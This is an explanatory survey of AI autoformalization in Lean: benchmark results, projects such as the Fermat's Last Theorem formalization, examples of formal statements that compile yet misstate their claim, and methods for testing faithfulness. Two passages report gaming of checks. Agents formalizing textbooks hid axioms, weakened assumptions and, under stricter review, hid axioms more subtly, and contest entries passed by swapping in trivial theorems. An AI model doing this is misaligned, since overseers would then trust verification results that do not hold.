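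The difficulty of a task depended mostly on how much groundwork was missing. In Astra's accepted solutions, 94% of the code that the proofs relied on was in supporting definitions and lemmas, and 73% of the solutions introduced at least one new definition. The median solution added 319 lines. Astra's solutions tended to be longer for tasks that fewer models solved (correlation −0.84). Astra solved all 25 tasks on high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 on elliptic curves, which the other models also had trouble with.

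AutoformBench supplies the formal statements, so its scores measure how well systems prove them and build the supporting theory. The scores are not evidence that Astra could have translated 281 statements faithfully. The models' own definitions also do not affect what the final theorem means, because it refers only to definitions that people reviewed. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds, however strange the model's helper definitions are. This protection is lost when a system formalizes a paper from scratch, because its own definitions become part of what the theorem says.

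The models solved almost as many tasks without the textbook as with it, so the scores also don't measure how well models translate written proofs. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 and 133 (both comparisons used lower effort settings than those used for the Gemini score in the table and the main Opus score). In two cases, Opus succeeded only without the book, using a different argument that worked better in Lean. These proofs meet only the looser standard of proof autoformalization, so they are weak evidence of whether the textbook's own argument was sound.

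### LoCoBench and the translation of meaning

LoCoBench, introduced in *AIProver* in October 2026, tests translation from prose to a complete Lean file. Of its 771 test problems, 700 are theorems from Mizar's library, chosen for their long proofs. The other 71 come from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. None had a public Lean version for a model to copy. A coding agent turned the Mizar code into English, and the systems being tested then had to turn the English into Lean.

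Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, checked whether each translation preserved the meaning. Each judge compared the Lean statement with the original Mizar code, and also restated the Lean in English and compared that with the English problem. A translation passed only if all four verdicts were favourable. The textbook problems had no Mizar version, so the judges used only the English comparison for those.

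The following table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of four attempts succeeded.

| System | Compiles | Complete proof of the right statement | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single reply | 89.4% | 23.0% | not given |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% | $0.53 |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% | $0.32 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% | $0.81 |
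| AIProver with Codex | 98.7% | 62.4% | $0.85 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Code | 100% | 72.5% | $2.03 |
| AIProver with Claude Code | 100% | 79.8% | $1.55 |

Numina-Lean-Agent also gives a coding agent tools for Lean. With it, Claude Code produced code that compiled for every problem, but more than a quarter of the problems never got a correct translation. Unfinished proofs were rarely the reason, since counting correct statements with unfinished proofs raises the score only from 72.5% to 72.6%. The hard part for these agents was translating the statement correctly, a step that AutoformBench leaves out.

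AIProver combines a trained open-weight model with software that controls it, and Claude Code and Codex can call it for help. The coding agent is instructed to compare every returned file with the English and repair the statement if necessary. This check probably explains some of AIProver's advantage, since the developers say that rival systems aim only for code that compiles. The comparison with plain Claude Code is somewhat unfair because plain Claude Code had no access to Lean or Mathlib. Even AIProver with Claude Code reached only 70.7% on problems about logic and foundations, compared with 95.0% in algebra.

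These percentages are harder to interpret than a kernel's verdict. Counting the best of four attempts overstates every system's performance, because a person with four translations would still have to work out which one was right. Requiring several favourable verdicts has the opposite effect, because any judge can reject a good translation. Most of the English in the tests was back-translated from formal code, so real papers may be harder to translate. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra, which might have done better. AIProver's developers didn't score whether the proofs followed the written reasoning, because they know of no reliable way to check it.

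### Fermat's Last Theorem, research papers and whole textbooks

Large projects show what systems can do when people choose the target and let agents run for days. Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, and Armstrong formalized a series of papers on differential equations. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta researchers worked through 26 textbooks. Josef Urban had earlier translated part of a topology textbook at much lower cost, in a project summarized in The Prompt Index's *Autoformalization on a Shoestring*.

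| Project | Date | Lines of code | Time | Cost or computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology textbook (part) | December 2025 to January 2026 | 130,000 | 2 weeks | about $100, plus a $200 monthly subscription |
| 26 textbooks (71% of statements) | May 2026 | 484,000 | about a week per book | 183 billion tokens |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 13 million | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens |
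| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | September to October 2026 | 414,000 | about 48 hours | $200 monthly subscriptions |
| 145-page paper on anomalous diffusion | September to October 2026 | 270,000 | about 36 hours | $200 monthly subscriptions |

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Using Mathlib's definition, written out in full, the Lean statement is

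```lean
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for anyone to check, but the proof is very long. It follows the argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, which assumes a counterexample exists and builds an elliptic curve from it. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that an algebraic object attached to the curve can't be broken into smaller pieces. Wiles's method shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. By Ribet's theorem, there would then have to be a modular form of a type that doesn't exist, so there can be no counterexample.

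Dozens of Claude agents formalized all of this between August 7 and August 17, and Anthropic published the result in September. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, nearly all of them stated by the agents, and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. People wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents often greatly overestimated how long the work would take. According to Anthropic's timeline, on the morning of the fifth day they still estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

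Anthropic has not published the cost in dollars. Six billion output tokens would cost $150,000 at the list price of Claude Opus 5, excluding input tokens. The agents used an internal model with no list price, so the actual cost could be quite different. Anthropic also reports a much smaller project in which agents using three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

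Armstrong's projects suggest that individual mathematicians can now do similar work on their own subjects. Within weeks of the appearance of a new paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol on the limits of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, Armstrong and collaborators had formalized it in Lean. The work took a day or two and produced 87,000 lines. By comparison, Min and colleagues report that the human formalization of the odd order theorem, a famous result in algebra, took six years, and that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a collaborative project in Lean, took a year and a half.

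Formalizing a whole textbook is still difficult. Rammal and colleagues ran their system, AutoformBot, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was several releases behind by the autumn. It formalized 2,855 of 4,007 textbook statements. It used 0.6 billion tokens to formalize 175 of 177 statements in real analysis, which Mathlib covers well, and 45 billion to formalize 74 of 185 on Lie groups. The researchers stopped working on a book once each further success required exponentially more computing.

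Their count also rests on lenient criteria. Three LLM judges decided whether each statement was faithful, although experts who inspected one book broadly agreed with them. A theorem could count as finished even if it used another theorem from the book whose proof still contained `sorry`. The agents also tried to get around the rules by hiding axioms deep in the code or weakening assumptions. Some replaced a complex object, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified definition, which affected every theorem built on it. Stricter review reduced these problems, but the agents then hid axioms more subtly.

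Nearly all of these results are in Lean. Less is known about Isabelle, since neither AutoformBench nor LoCoBench covers it. PutnamBench has an Isabelle version, but in July 2024 existing methods could solve no more than a handful of its problems, and the perfect scores of 2026 are for Lean. The best recent evidence on Isabelle is Traytel's project in financial mathematics, which Claude completed with little guidance. Urban's topology project used Megalodon, a proof checker with far fewer users than Isabelle, so models can evidently work in a formal language without a library the size of Mathlib.

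### Should people formalize everything now?

Some people think it is time to formalize all known mathematics. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) endorses mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a coordinated public project modeled on the Human Genome Project. Lichtman estimates that it would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, roughly 770 times the length of the Fermat proof. A separate proposal from the think tank IFP aims to finish within five years.

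Asher mainly argues that every new result depends on old ones. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof is short but uses class field theory, a large body of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A formalization that assumed two results from this theory took about 33,000 lines, while one that assumed nothing took 1.2 million. Each project now formalizes its own prerequisites, often in forms that nobody else can use. A shared library would let people do this work once.

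Several leading figures in formalization object to the hurry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026) support the goal but argue that formal code "is not worth much if nobody uses it". Their first example is the company Math, Inc.'s formalization of sphere-packing results. The mathematicians already working on the eight-dimensional case found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than starting again, so they threw it away. Avigad and colleagues think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value either. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so confirming it added little, and Buzzard is continuing with a separate formalization of a more modern proof.

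Avigad and colleagues think the purpose of formalizing a known theorem is to make mathematics easier to extend and understand, and that building a good library requires reworking definitions until they are general and convenient. They consider a bad formalization of existing results worse than none, and they fear that a rushed effort would waste millions of dollars and discourage people from doing the job well.

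Asher concedes much of this. The Fermat code proves its prerequisites only in the special cases it needs, which makes it hard to build on. Building it takes about five and a half hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and a full check takes another fifteen hours. Asher wants a single library with one definition for each concept, and Avigad and colleagues want something similar. They disagree mainly about whether speed is compatible with quality, and the large projects so far give more support to those who doubt that it is.

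Code that nobody reuses can still help the person who wrote it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using autoformalization to check parts of a long paper before writing the rest. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations may have five or six nearly independent parts, and an error in one can ruin the whole paper. Knowing that the finished parts are correct makes it safer to try riskier ideas. Taylor had taken only about ten hours of Lean classes, which was enough to confirm that the papers' results had been translated properly.

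The objection about unused code is also weaker when the theorem is new. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean code mattered for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because it convinced people the result was correct even though they could hardly follow the written proof. Oversight mostly deals with cases like this, where nobody yet knows whether a model is right, and a formal proof may be worth having even if people discard it afterwards. Quality still matters, because a statement that uses definitions from a well-tested library leaves people much less to check.

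## How can a formal statement compile and still say the wrong thing?

When Lean compiles a statement, it checks only that every name exists and that the parts fit together. It would reject a comparison between a number and a set, for example. A formal statement, F, can pass this check and still differ from the intended claim, S, and the consequences depend on how they differ.

If the formal statement F is stronger than the informal statement S, meaning that F implies S, then a proof of F also proves S. The main risk is that F is false although S is true. In that case no proof of F will compile, and somebody may look for the reason. If F is weaker, so that S implies F but F does not imply S, then F can be true and easy to prove even when S is false.

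### Missing assumptions

The extreme value theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give this faithful translation, here in standard Lean notation:

```lean
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
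    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

In English, the formal statement means that if K is compact and nonempty and f is continuous on K, then K contains a point x where f is at least as large as anywhere else in K. Without `hne`, the statement still compiles, but it also covers the empty set, which is compact. The statement is then false, because the empty set contains no such point. The original English sentence leaves out "nonempty" because mathematicians take it for granted, so a word-for-word translation will leave it out too.

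Models also drop assumptions that are in the text. Another of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples is the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, which roughly means that one standard of closeness works across the whole interval. The translation left out "closed". Without that word, the statement is false for the function 1/x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, since 1/x gets steeper without limit near 0. People can miss such omissions too. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) report that most of their human reviewers accepted a translation that lacked the assumption a ≤ b, though the statement is false whenever b is smaller than a.

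A translator can also lose an assumption by choosing too general a structure. If a homomorphism between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. One model's translation used monoids instead, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. This version is false. For example, the whole numbers from 0 up form a monoid under addition, and 0 and 1 form a monoid in which combining two values means taking the larger. The homomorphism that sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1 sends only the identity to the identity, but it sends both 1 and 2 to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh nevertheless treat the change to monoids as a difference of convention that their proof-based test can't detect.

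### Conventions of the library

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how a careless translation can go wrong. Its example amounts to this:

```lean
def CarelessFermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ x y z : ℕ, x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows x, y and z to be any elements of `ℕ` is false, because `ℕ` contains 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition still compiles, even though the statement can't be proved. Mathlib's version avoids the problem by excluding 0.

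Zhang and colleagues describe a case that is harder to spot. A textbook asks the reader to prove that a nonempty set of n × n real matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. An agent running GPT-5.2 translated it, in simplified form, like this:

```lean
theorem one_mem {n : ℕ} (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
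    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by sorry
```

The textbook assumes, without saying so, that every matrix in the set has an inverse. The translation omits this assumption, even though it looks like a word-for-word match. Singular matrices have no inverse, but functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets the inverse of a singular matrix to 0. The set that contains only the zero matrix then meets all three stated assumptions, since 0 · 0 = 0 and the "inverse" of 0 is 0. It doesn't contain the identity, so the statement is false for every n ≥ 1. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

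Lean also uses default values in calculus. `deriv f x` stands for the derivative of f at x, and it is 0 when there is no derivative, as Ma (2026) warns in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*. Ma's example is the step function H, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 from 0 onward. It jumps at 0, so it has no derivative there, yet `deriv H 0 = 0` is true. The statement that the derivative exists and equals 0 is `HasDerivAt H 0 0`, which is false.

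The problem such an expression causes depends on where it appears. If `deriv f x = 0` is an assumption, the theorem also covers functions that the source meant to exclude, and it may become false, as it did with the matrices. If it is the conclusion, it is weaker than the source's conclusion and may be provable for a function that has no derivative at `x`.

### Statements that are too weak

Changing the order of "there exists" and "for every" in the extreme value theorem gives a statement that is true but worthless:

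```lean
theorem evt_swapped {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_rfl⟩
```

This means that for every point y in K, there is a point x where f is at least as large as at y. Since x may now depend on y, we can choose x = y. The last line is a complete proof that does this, and it uses neither continuity nor compactness.

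Swapping the quantifiers in the other direction makes a statement stronger. "Every whole number has a larger one" becomes "some whole number is larger than all of them", which is false. A proof attempt therefore exposes some quantifier errors but not others.

Contradictory assumptions make a theorem empty, as the mistaken `p = 4` did for the theorem about odd primes. Take the fact that every strictly decreasing sequence of positive numbers converges, and suppose a translator writes:

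```lean
theorem decreasing_converges (a : ℕ → ℕ) (ha : StrictAnti a)
    (hpos : ∀ n, 0 < a n) :
    ∃ L, Filter.Tendsto a Filter.atTop (nhds L) := by sorry
```

In the source, `a` was meant to be a sequence of real numbers, so its type should have been `ℕ → ℝ`. With `ℕ → ℕ`, the terms are whole numbers from 0 up, which can't keep decreasing forever. The theorem is therefore about sequences that don't exist, and Lean would accept a proof that they converge as well as a proof that they don't. Zhang and colleagues found statements with vacuous assumptions in the output of real systems, along with tautologies and conditions that a model had replaced with the placeholder `True`.

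A condition can also always hold without looking like a placeholder. One of the textbook statements in *Beyond Compilation* concerns an analytic function g on a connected open region Z of the complex plane. It says that g has a logarithm exactly when two conditions hold: g is never 0, and g takes every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The GPT-5.2 agent wrote the second condition as

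```lean
∀ x : ↑Z, ∀ γ : Path x x, ∃ γ₀ : Path (g (x : ℂ)) (g (x : ℂ)),
  Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

In English, the formal statement is that for every loop γ in Z, some loop γ₀ starting at g(x) can shrink to a point. γ₀ doesn't have to be related to γ, so the constant loop at g(x) always works. Requiring γ₀ to be the image of γ would not be enough to fix the statement, because the code lets loops shrink in the whole plane, where they can cross 0.

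Because the second condition is always true, the theorem reduces to the claim that g has a logarithm exactly when g is never 0. That is false for g(z) = z on the plane without 0, so an attempt to prove the whole equivalence would fail. But if the textbook had claimed only that a function with a logarithm meets both conditions, the translation would have been provable, even though its part about loops added nothing to the claim.

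A special case can also take the place of a general theorem. Even the "faithful" extreme value theorem above is about sets of real numbers only. This is probably what a first course in analysis means by "compact set", but a topology book means a set in any topological space. The general version has a different first line:

```lean
theorem evt_general {X : Type*} [TopologicalSpace X] {K : Set X}
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
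    {f : X → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

The English sentence is the same in both books, so a translator has to know which one it came from.

Sometimes nobody misstates what the code proves, but a reader may still assume it proves more. One of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, without restrictions. According to Xena, the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result, but someone who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

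### One symbol with several meanings

Ma lists six formal readings of the integral sign, including the Riemann integral that students learn first, the more general Lebesgue integral, and the relation between a function and its antiderivative. The choice can decide whether a statement is true. Consider the claim that the integral of (sin x)/x from 1 to infinity exists. One reading is

```lean
∃ L : ℝ, Filter.Tendsto
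  (fun R : ℝ => ∫ x in (1:ℝ)..R, Real.sin x / x)
  Filter.atTop (nhds L)
```

This says that the integral from 1 to R approaches some number L as R grows. It is true, because the positive and negative waves of the sine increasingly cancel. Another reading is

```lean
MeasureTheory.IntegrableOn (fun x : ℝ => Real.sin x / x) (Set.Ici 1)
```

This version requires the function to be Lebesgue integrable on the whole half-line, which means the integral of its absolute value must be finite. Taking the absolute value removes the cancellation and makes that integral infinite, so the statement is false.

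Infinite sums have the same ambiguity, and here it can cause an error that a proof won't reveal. Zhang and colleagues examined a translation of a textbook statement that assumed a series converges. The Lean version used Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers holds only if the series also converges when every term is replaced by its absolute value. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges but fails that test, so the Lean theorem covered fewer series than the textbook's. Two LLM judges and two of three human reviewers accepted the translation, and only a later check with Lean revealed the problem.

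### Why provable errors matter more for oversight

Trying to prove a false statement wastes effort, but the failed proof sometimes exposes a mistake in the source. One textbook in Zhang and colleagues' collection states that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset of X and X is Hausdorff (any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap). In fact, Y has to be Hausdorff, not X. A faithful translation of the textbook's sentence is therefore false, and an overseer would want to know that.

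There is no such warning when a statement is too weak. Suppose a model claims that every continuous function on a nonempty bounded set attains its maximum. This is false, because on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the function f(x) = x gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. A faithful translation therefore has no proof. But if the translator swaps the quantifiers, the one-line proof above still works, because it never used compactness. The overseer then has a theorem that Lean has checked, even though the model's claim is false.

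Mohammad and Sheikh tested how well a proof attempt reveals errors in a formal statement. They put errors of known kinds into Lean statements and rejected every statement that a simple automatic prover couldn't prove, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. This caught 62% of the missing assumptions, 46% of the quantifier errors and 18% of the errors in converting between types. Some of the rejected statements were probably true but too hard for the prover, so a stronger prover might catch fewer errors.

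They also argue that errors like the swapped extreme value theorem are the most likely to occur in practice because they remain provable. It seems safer to say they are the most likely to survive filtering. Models may well produce many false statements, but a system that discards whatever it can't prove will remove those and keep the weak ones.

### The force in the Navier–Stokes problem

A formal statement can match its text exactly and still not answer the question people had in mind. Mathematicians have argued over such a case since September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The official description, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the equations for a fluid with velocity u and pressure p as

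∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  div u = 0,

where ν is the viscosity and f is an external force, such as gravity. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time.

Fefferman's description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. According to statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist when there is no force. According to C and D, which allow a smooth force, they can fail to exist. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. According to its theorem, for every viscosity there is some smooth force, zero outside a bounded region, that drives a fluid from rest to a blow-up while the energy stays finite.

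To construct the force, one designs a flow that blows up, substitutes it into the equations, and takes the remainder as f. The hard part is making the enormous terms on both sides cancel precisely enough that f stays smooth even as the flow's speed becomes infinite.

Most experts had been thinking about fluids without an external force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls statement C a loophole. He quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who accepts that the prize problem is settled but says, "The most important problem is unsolved." Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa on forced blow-ups prepared the way, replies that every known fluid is subject to some external force, so including one makes complete sense.

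Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, call the result a major advance on the prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules also favour the written text, since solutions are judged against the problem's official description. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

By OpenAI's account, people gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The option of using a force therefore came from the researchers and, before them, from Fefferman, so Howlett gives the model too much credit in writing that it "found and exploited a loophole". A faithful Lean version of statement C has to include the force, so this was not a translation error either. Even a careful comparison of the Lean code with the official text could not have shown that many mathematicians cared more about a different question.

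The difference between the two questions became clearer within two weeks. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) considered flows that share two features with OpenAI's: they are perfectly symmetric around an axis in a shrinking core, and their average around that axis obeys certain growth bounds. They proved that such a flow can't blow up if the force is suitably bounded and real analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A force of zero meets both conditions, so one can't simply remove the force from OpenAI's construction and still get a blowup.

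Howlett concludes that OpenAI's method can never be extended to the full problem. The theorem supports this for flows with both features, but it doesn't rule out an unforced blow-up in other flows. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster obtained one with heavy use of AI, as Tao (2026) noted on November 20 in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Constantin and colleagues' theorem implies that this flow lacks at least one of the two features.

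## How can one test whether a translation is faithful?

Precision and recall measure how well a test of faithfulness agrees with experts. Precision is the share of accepted translations that experts also consider faithful. Recall is the share of faithful translations that the test accepts. Precision matters more for oversight, because low recall leads to extra translation attempts, while a false acceptance lets people believe that Lean has verified the original claim when it has verified a different one.

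The easiest test is to compile the statement. A faithful translation has to compile, so the test has perfect recall, but its precision depends heavily on the material. For *ShadowBench*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 242 compiling translations of graduate and research-level theorems from six agent set-ups, and two experts judged only 43 of them (17.8%) faithful. On the easier exercises of ProofNet, 80% of the compiling translations by Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, were faithful. An early version of ShadowBench was also used in a public contest in 2026, where many of the low-scoring entries passed Lean's check by replacing the theorem with a trivial statement. None of the five teams with the highest compile rates was among the five whose statements were closest to the intended ones.

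Another cheap test compares the text of a translation with that of a correct one. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short sequences of words that the two have in common. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FORMALALIGN*, show how this goes wrong with a puzzle about a planet where 7 ligs equal 4 lags and 9 lags equal 20 lugs. The task is to show that 80 lugs are worth 63 ligs. One translation, with its variables renamed, was

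```lean
theorem larky (lig lag lug : ℝ) (hpos : 0 < lig ∧ 0 < lag ∧ 0 < lug)
    (hlag : 9 * lag = 20 * lug) (hlig : 7 * lig = 4 * lag) :
    80 * lug = 63 := by sorry
```

The conclusion should be `63 * lig = 80 * lug`. Without `lig`, the conclusion is that 80 times the value of a lug is 63, which doesn't follow. The incorrect statement still compiles, and its BLEU score is 0.90 out of 1 because almost every symbol is right. BLEU also penalizes correct translations that use different words from the reference.

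### Translating back into English

In back-translation, a model turns the formal statement into English without seeing the original, and a model or a person then compares the two English versions. The person doesn't need to know Lean. *FMC* (2025), a project on competition problems, used one short prompt to have a model translate the Lean code with no analysis, and another to have a model compare the two problems and call them different if any condition or goal differs.

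Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, compared a version of this test with human labels on problems from China's university entrance exam. The test had 93% precision but only 50% recall, so it rejected half of the good translations. Rewording probably explains much of the low recall, because translating a sentence into formal language and back can change its wording a lot without changing the mathematics.

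Back-translation can also hide an error. In the theorem about sets of matrices closed under products and inverses, for example, the error comes from Mathlib's definition of the inverse, which is 0 for a singular matrix. A fluent back-translation renders `A⁻¹` as "the inverse of A", which matches the textbook's sentence exactly and doesn't show that definition. *SEMANTEQ* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) also cites an audit of miniF2F by Yousefzadeh and Cao in which a back-translation judge and manual review often disagreed.

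### Trained scores and checklists

FormalAlign, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, gives each pair of English and Lean statements a score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate English into Lean and, at the same time, to give matching statements similar internal representations. The score is the average of two numbers:

- The certainty is exp((1/n) Σ log pⱼ), where n is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the Lean statement and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to the j-th token, given the English and the tokens before it.
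- The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the representations of the English and the Lean. It is close to 1 when they point in almost the same direction.

The mistaken lig translation had a similarity of 0.94, so the missing variable hardly showed in the representations. But its certainty was only 0.25, which brought the average down to 0.59, below the threshold of 0.7, and FormalAlign correctly rejected it. Certainty measures how predictable the code is, however, so a faithful translation in an unusual style can also score low and be rejected.

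To test the method, Lu and colleagues took correct pairs and used rules to generate 21 bad translations for each. The rules changed a constant or an exponent, swapped = and ≠, changed the type of a variable, or attached the Lean code of a different problem. On theorems from Mathlib, which also supplied the training data, precision was 94% and recall 86%. On the miniF2F test problems these fell to 67% and 63%, and GPT-4, now a very old model, was better at picking the correct translation out of the candidates. Some of the labels are also wrong, because one rule adds a new real variable that the theorem never uses. This leaves the theorem's meaning unchanged, but FormalAlign was supposed to reject the result.

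An LLM needs no special training to judge whether a translation is faithful. Yu and colleagues found that a plain DeepSeek-V3 judge accepted every faithful translation in their sample, but 27% of the translations it accepted were wrong. Their alternative, LeanScorer, uses one model call to split the English problem into premises and conclusions, and another to compare each item with the Lean code and rate it as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. A single major inconsistency reduces the total score to 0. Minor ones lower it, with a heavier penalty when there are several. They accepted translations that scored at least 0.6 out of 1.

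This raised precision from 73% to 94% but also rejected 11% of the faithful translations. The improvement seems real. *FormalRx* (2026) reports a reproduction with comparable performance, and *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) compares LeanScorer with a plain judge on a different set of translations, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both. It measures agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. LeanScorer scored 0.77 and the plain judge 0.60.

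A checklist can miss how the items fit together. Yu and colleagues found that LeanScorer sometimes passed statements that ended in `: True`. These statements contained all the problem's premises and its conclusion, so every item on the list had a match. But the conclusion was among the assumptions, which left only `True` to prove.

The accuracy of LLM judges also depends on the difficulty of the mathematics. Han and colleagues polled Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 three times each and took the majority of the nine votes. On ProofNet, the panel had a precision of 86.5% and a recall of 88.9%. On ShadowBench, where the translations include several definitions and lemmas of their own, the panel accepted 17 translations, 13 of which were wrong, and recognized only 4 of the 43 faithful ones.

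### Proving that two statements are equivalent

If a correct formal version of the theorem already exists, one can use Lean to test whether a new translation is equivalent to it, and the kernel checks the answer. Requiring only that each statement imply the other is far too weak a test, because any two true theorems pass it. Li and colleagues give the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". Mathlib contains proofs of both, so Lean can prove that each implies the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. A stronger prover will accept more unrelated pairs.

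Definitional equality, Lean's built-in notion of sameness, is much too strict a test of whether a translation is faithful. Two expressions are definitionally equal if they become identical once Lean unfolds the definitions and computes. For a natural number `n`, `n + 0` is definitionally equal to `n`, but `0 + n` is not, because of how addition is defined.

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes an intermediate test, BEq, which counts two statements as equivalent if Lean can prove each from the other using only a restricted set of proof steps. The paper's example is a fact about finite groups: if the number of elements is even, some element other than the identity is its own inverse. The translations differ in how they express "even".

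```lean
theorem Q {H : Type*} [Group H] [Fintype H]
    (heven : Even (Fintype.card H)) : ∃ x : H, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹ := by sorry

theorem P {H : Type*} [Group H] [Fintype H]
    (hmod : Fintype.card H % 2 = 0) : ∃ x : H, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹ := by
  have heven : Even (Fintype.card H) := by exact?
  exact Q heven
```

To derive `P` from `Q`, BEq assumes `Q` by leaving its proof as `sorry`. `P` assumes that the number of elements leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. The tactic `exact?` searches the library and finds Mathlib's theorem that this is equivalent to `Even`. The last line applies `Q`. The other direction works the same way, so BEq accepts the pair. Neither proof contains any group theory. Each only rewords the assumption and applies the other statement, so it is reasonable to say that the two statements make the same claim.

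BEq allows eleven tactics, which can introduce assumptions, rewrite, split a goal into parts or apply a known theorem. It excludes powerful tactics that might prove `P` from scratch. A language model tries to write the short proofs within these limits. On 200 expert-labelled pairs, every pair BEq accepted was equivalent, and it classified 90.5% of the pairs correctly.

When BEq finds no proof that two statements are equivalent, this is only weak evidence of a translation error, because BEq often misses equivalences that take more than a few simple steps to prove. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that BEq recognized only 47% of the correct translations on miniF2F and 16% on ProofNet, with precision close to 100% on both.

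Poiroux and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed list of proof strategies. Their test, BEq+, runs on an ordinary processor and gives the same answer every time. They assembled ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 translations that people had labelled as faithful or not, and BEq+ recognized 48.3% of the faithful ones. BEq+ can still be good for comparing systems, because its misses affect all of them. *DRIFT* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.974 between BEq+ scores and human scores for whole sets of translations. BEq+ is much less useful for checking a single theorem, because it misses about half of the faithful translations.

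### Which proofs should count?

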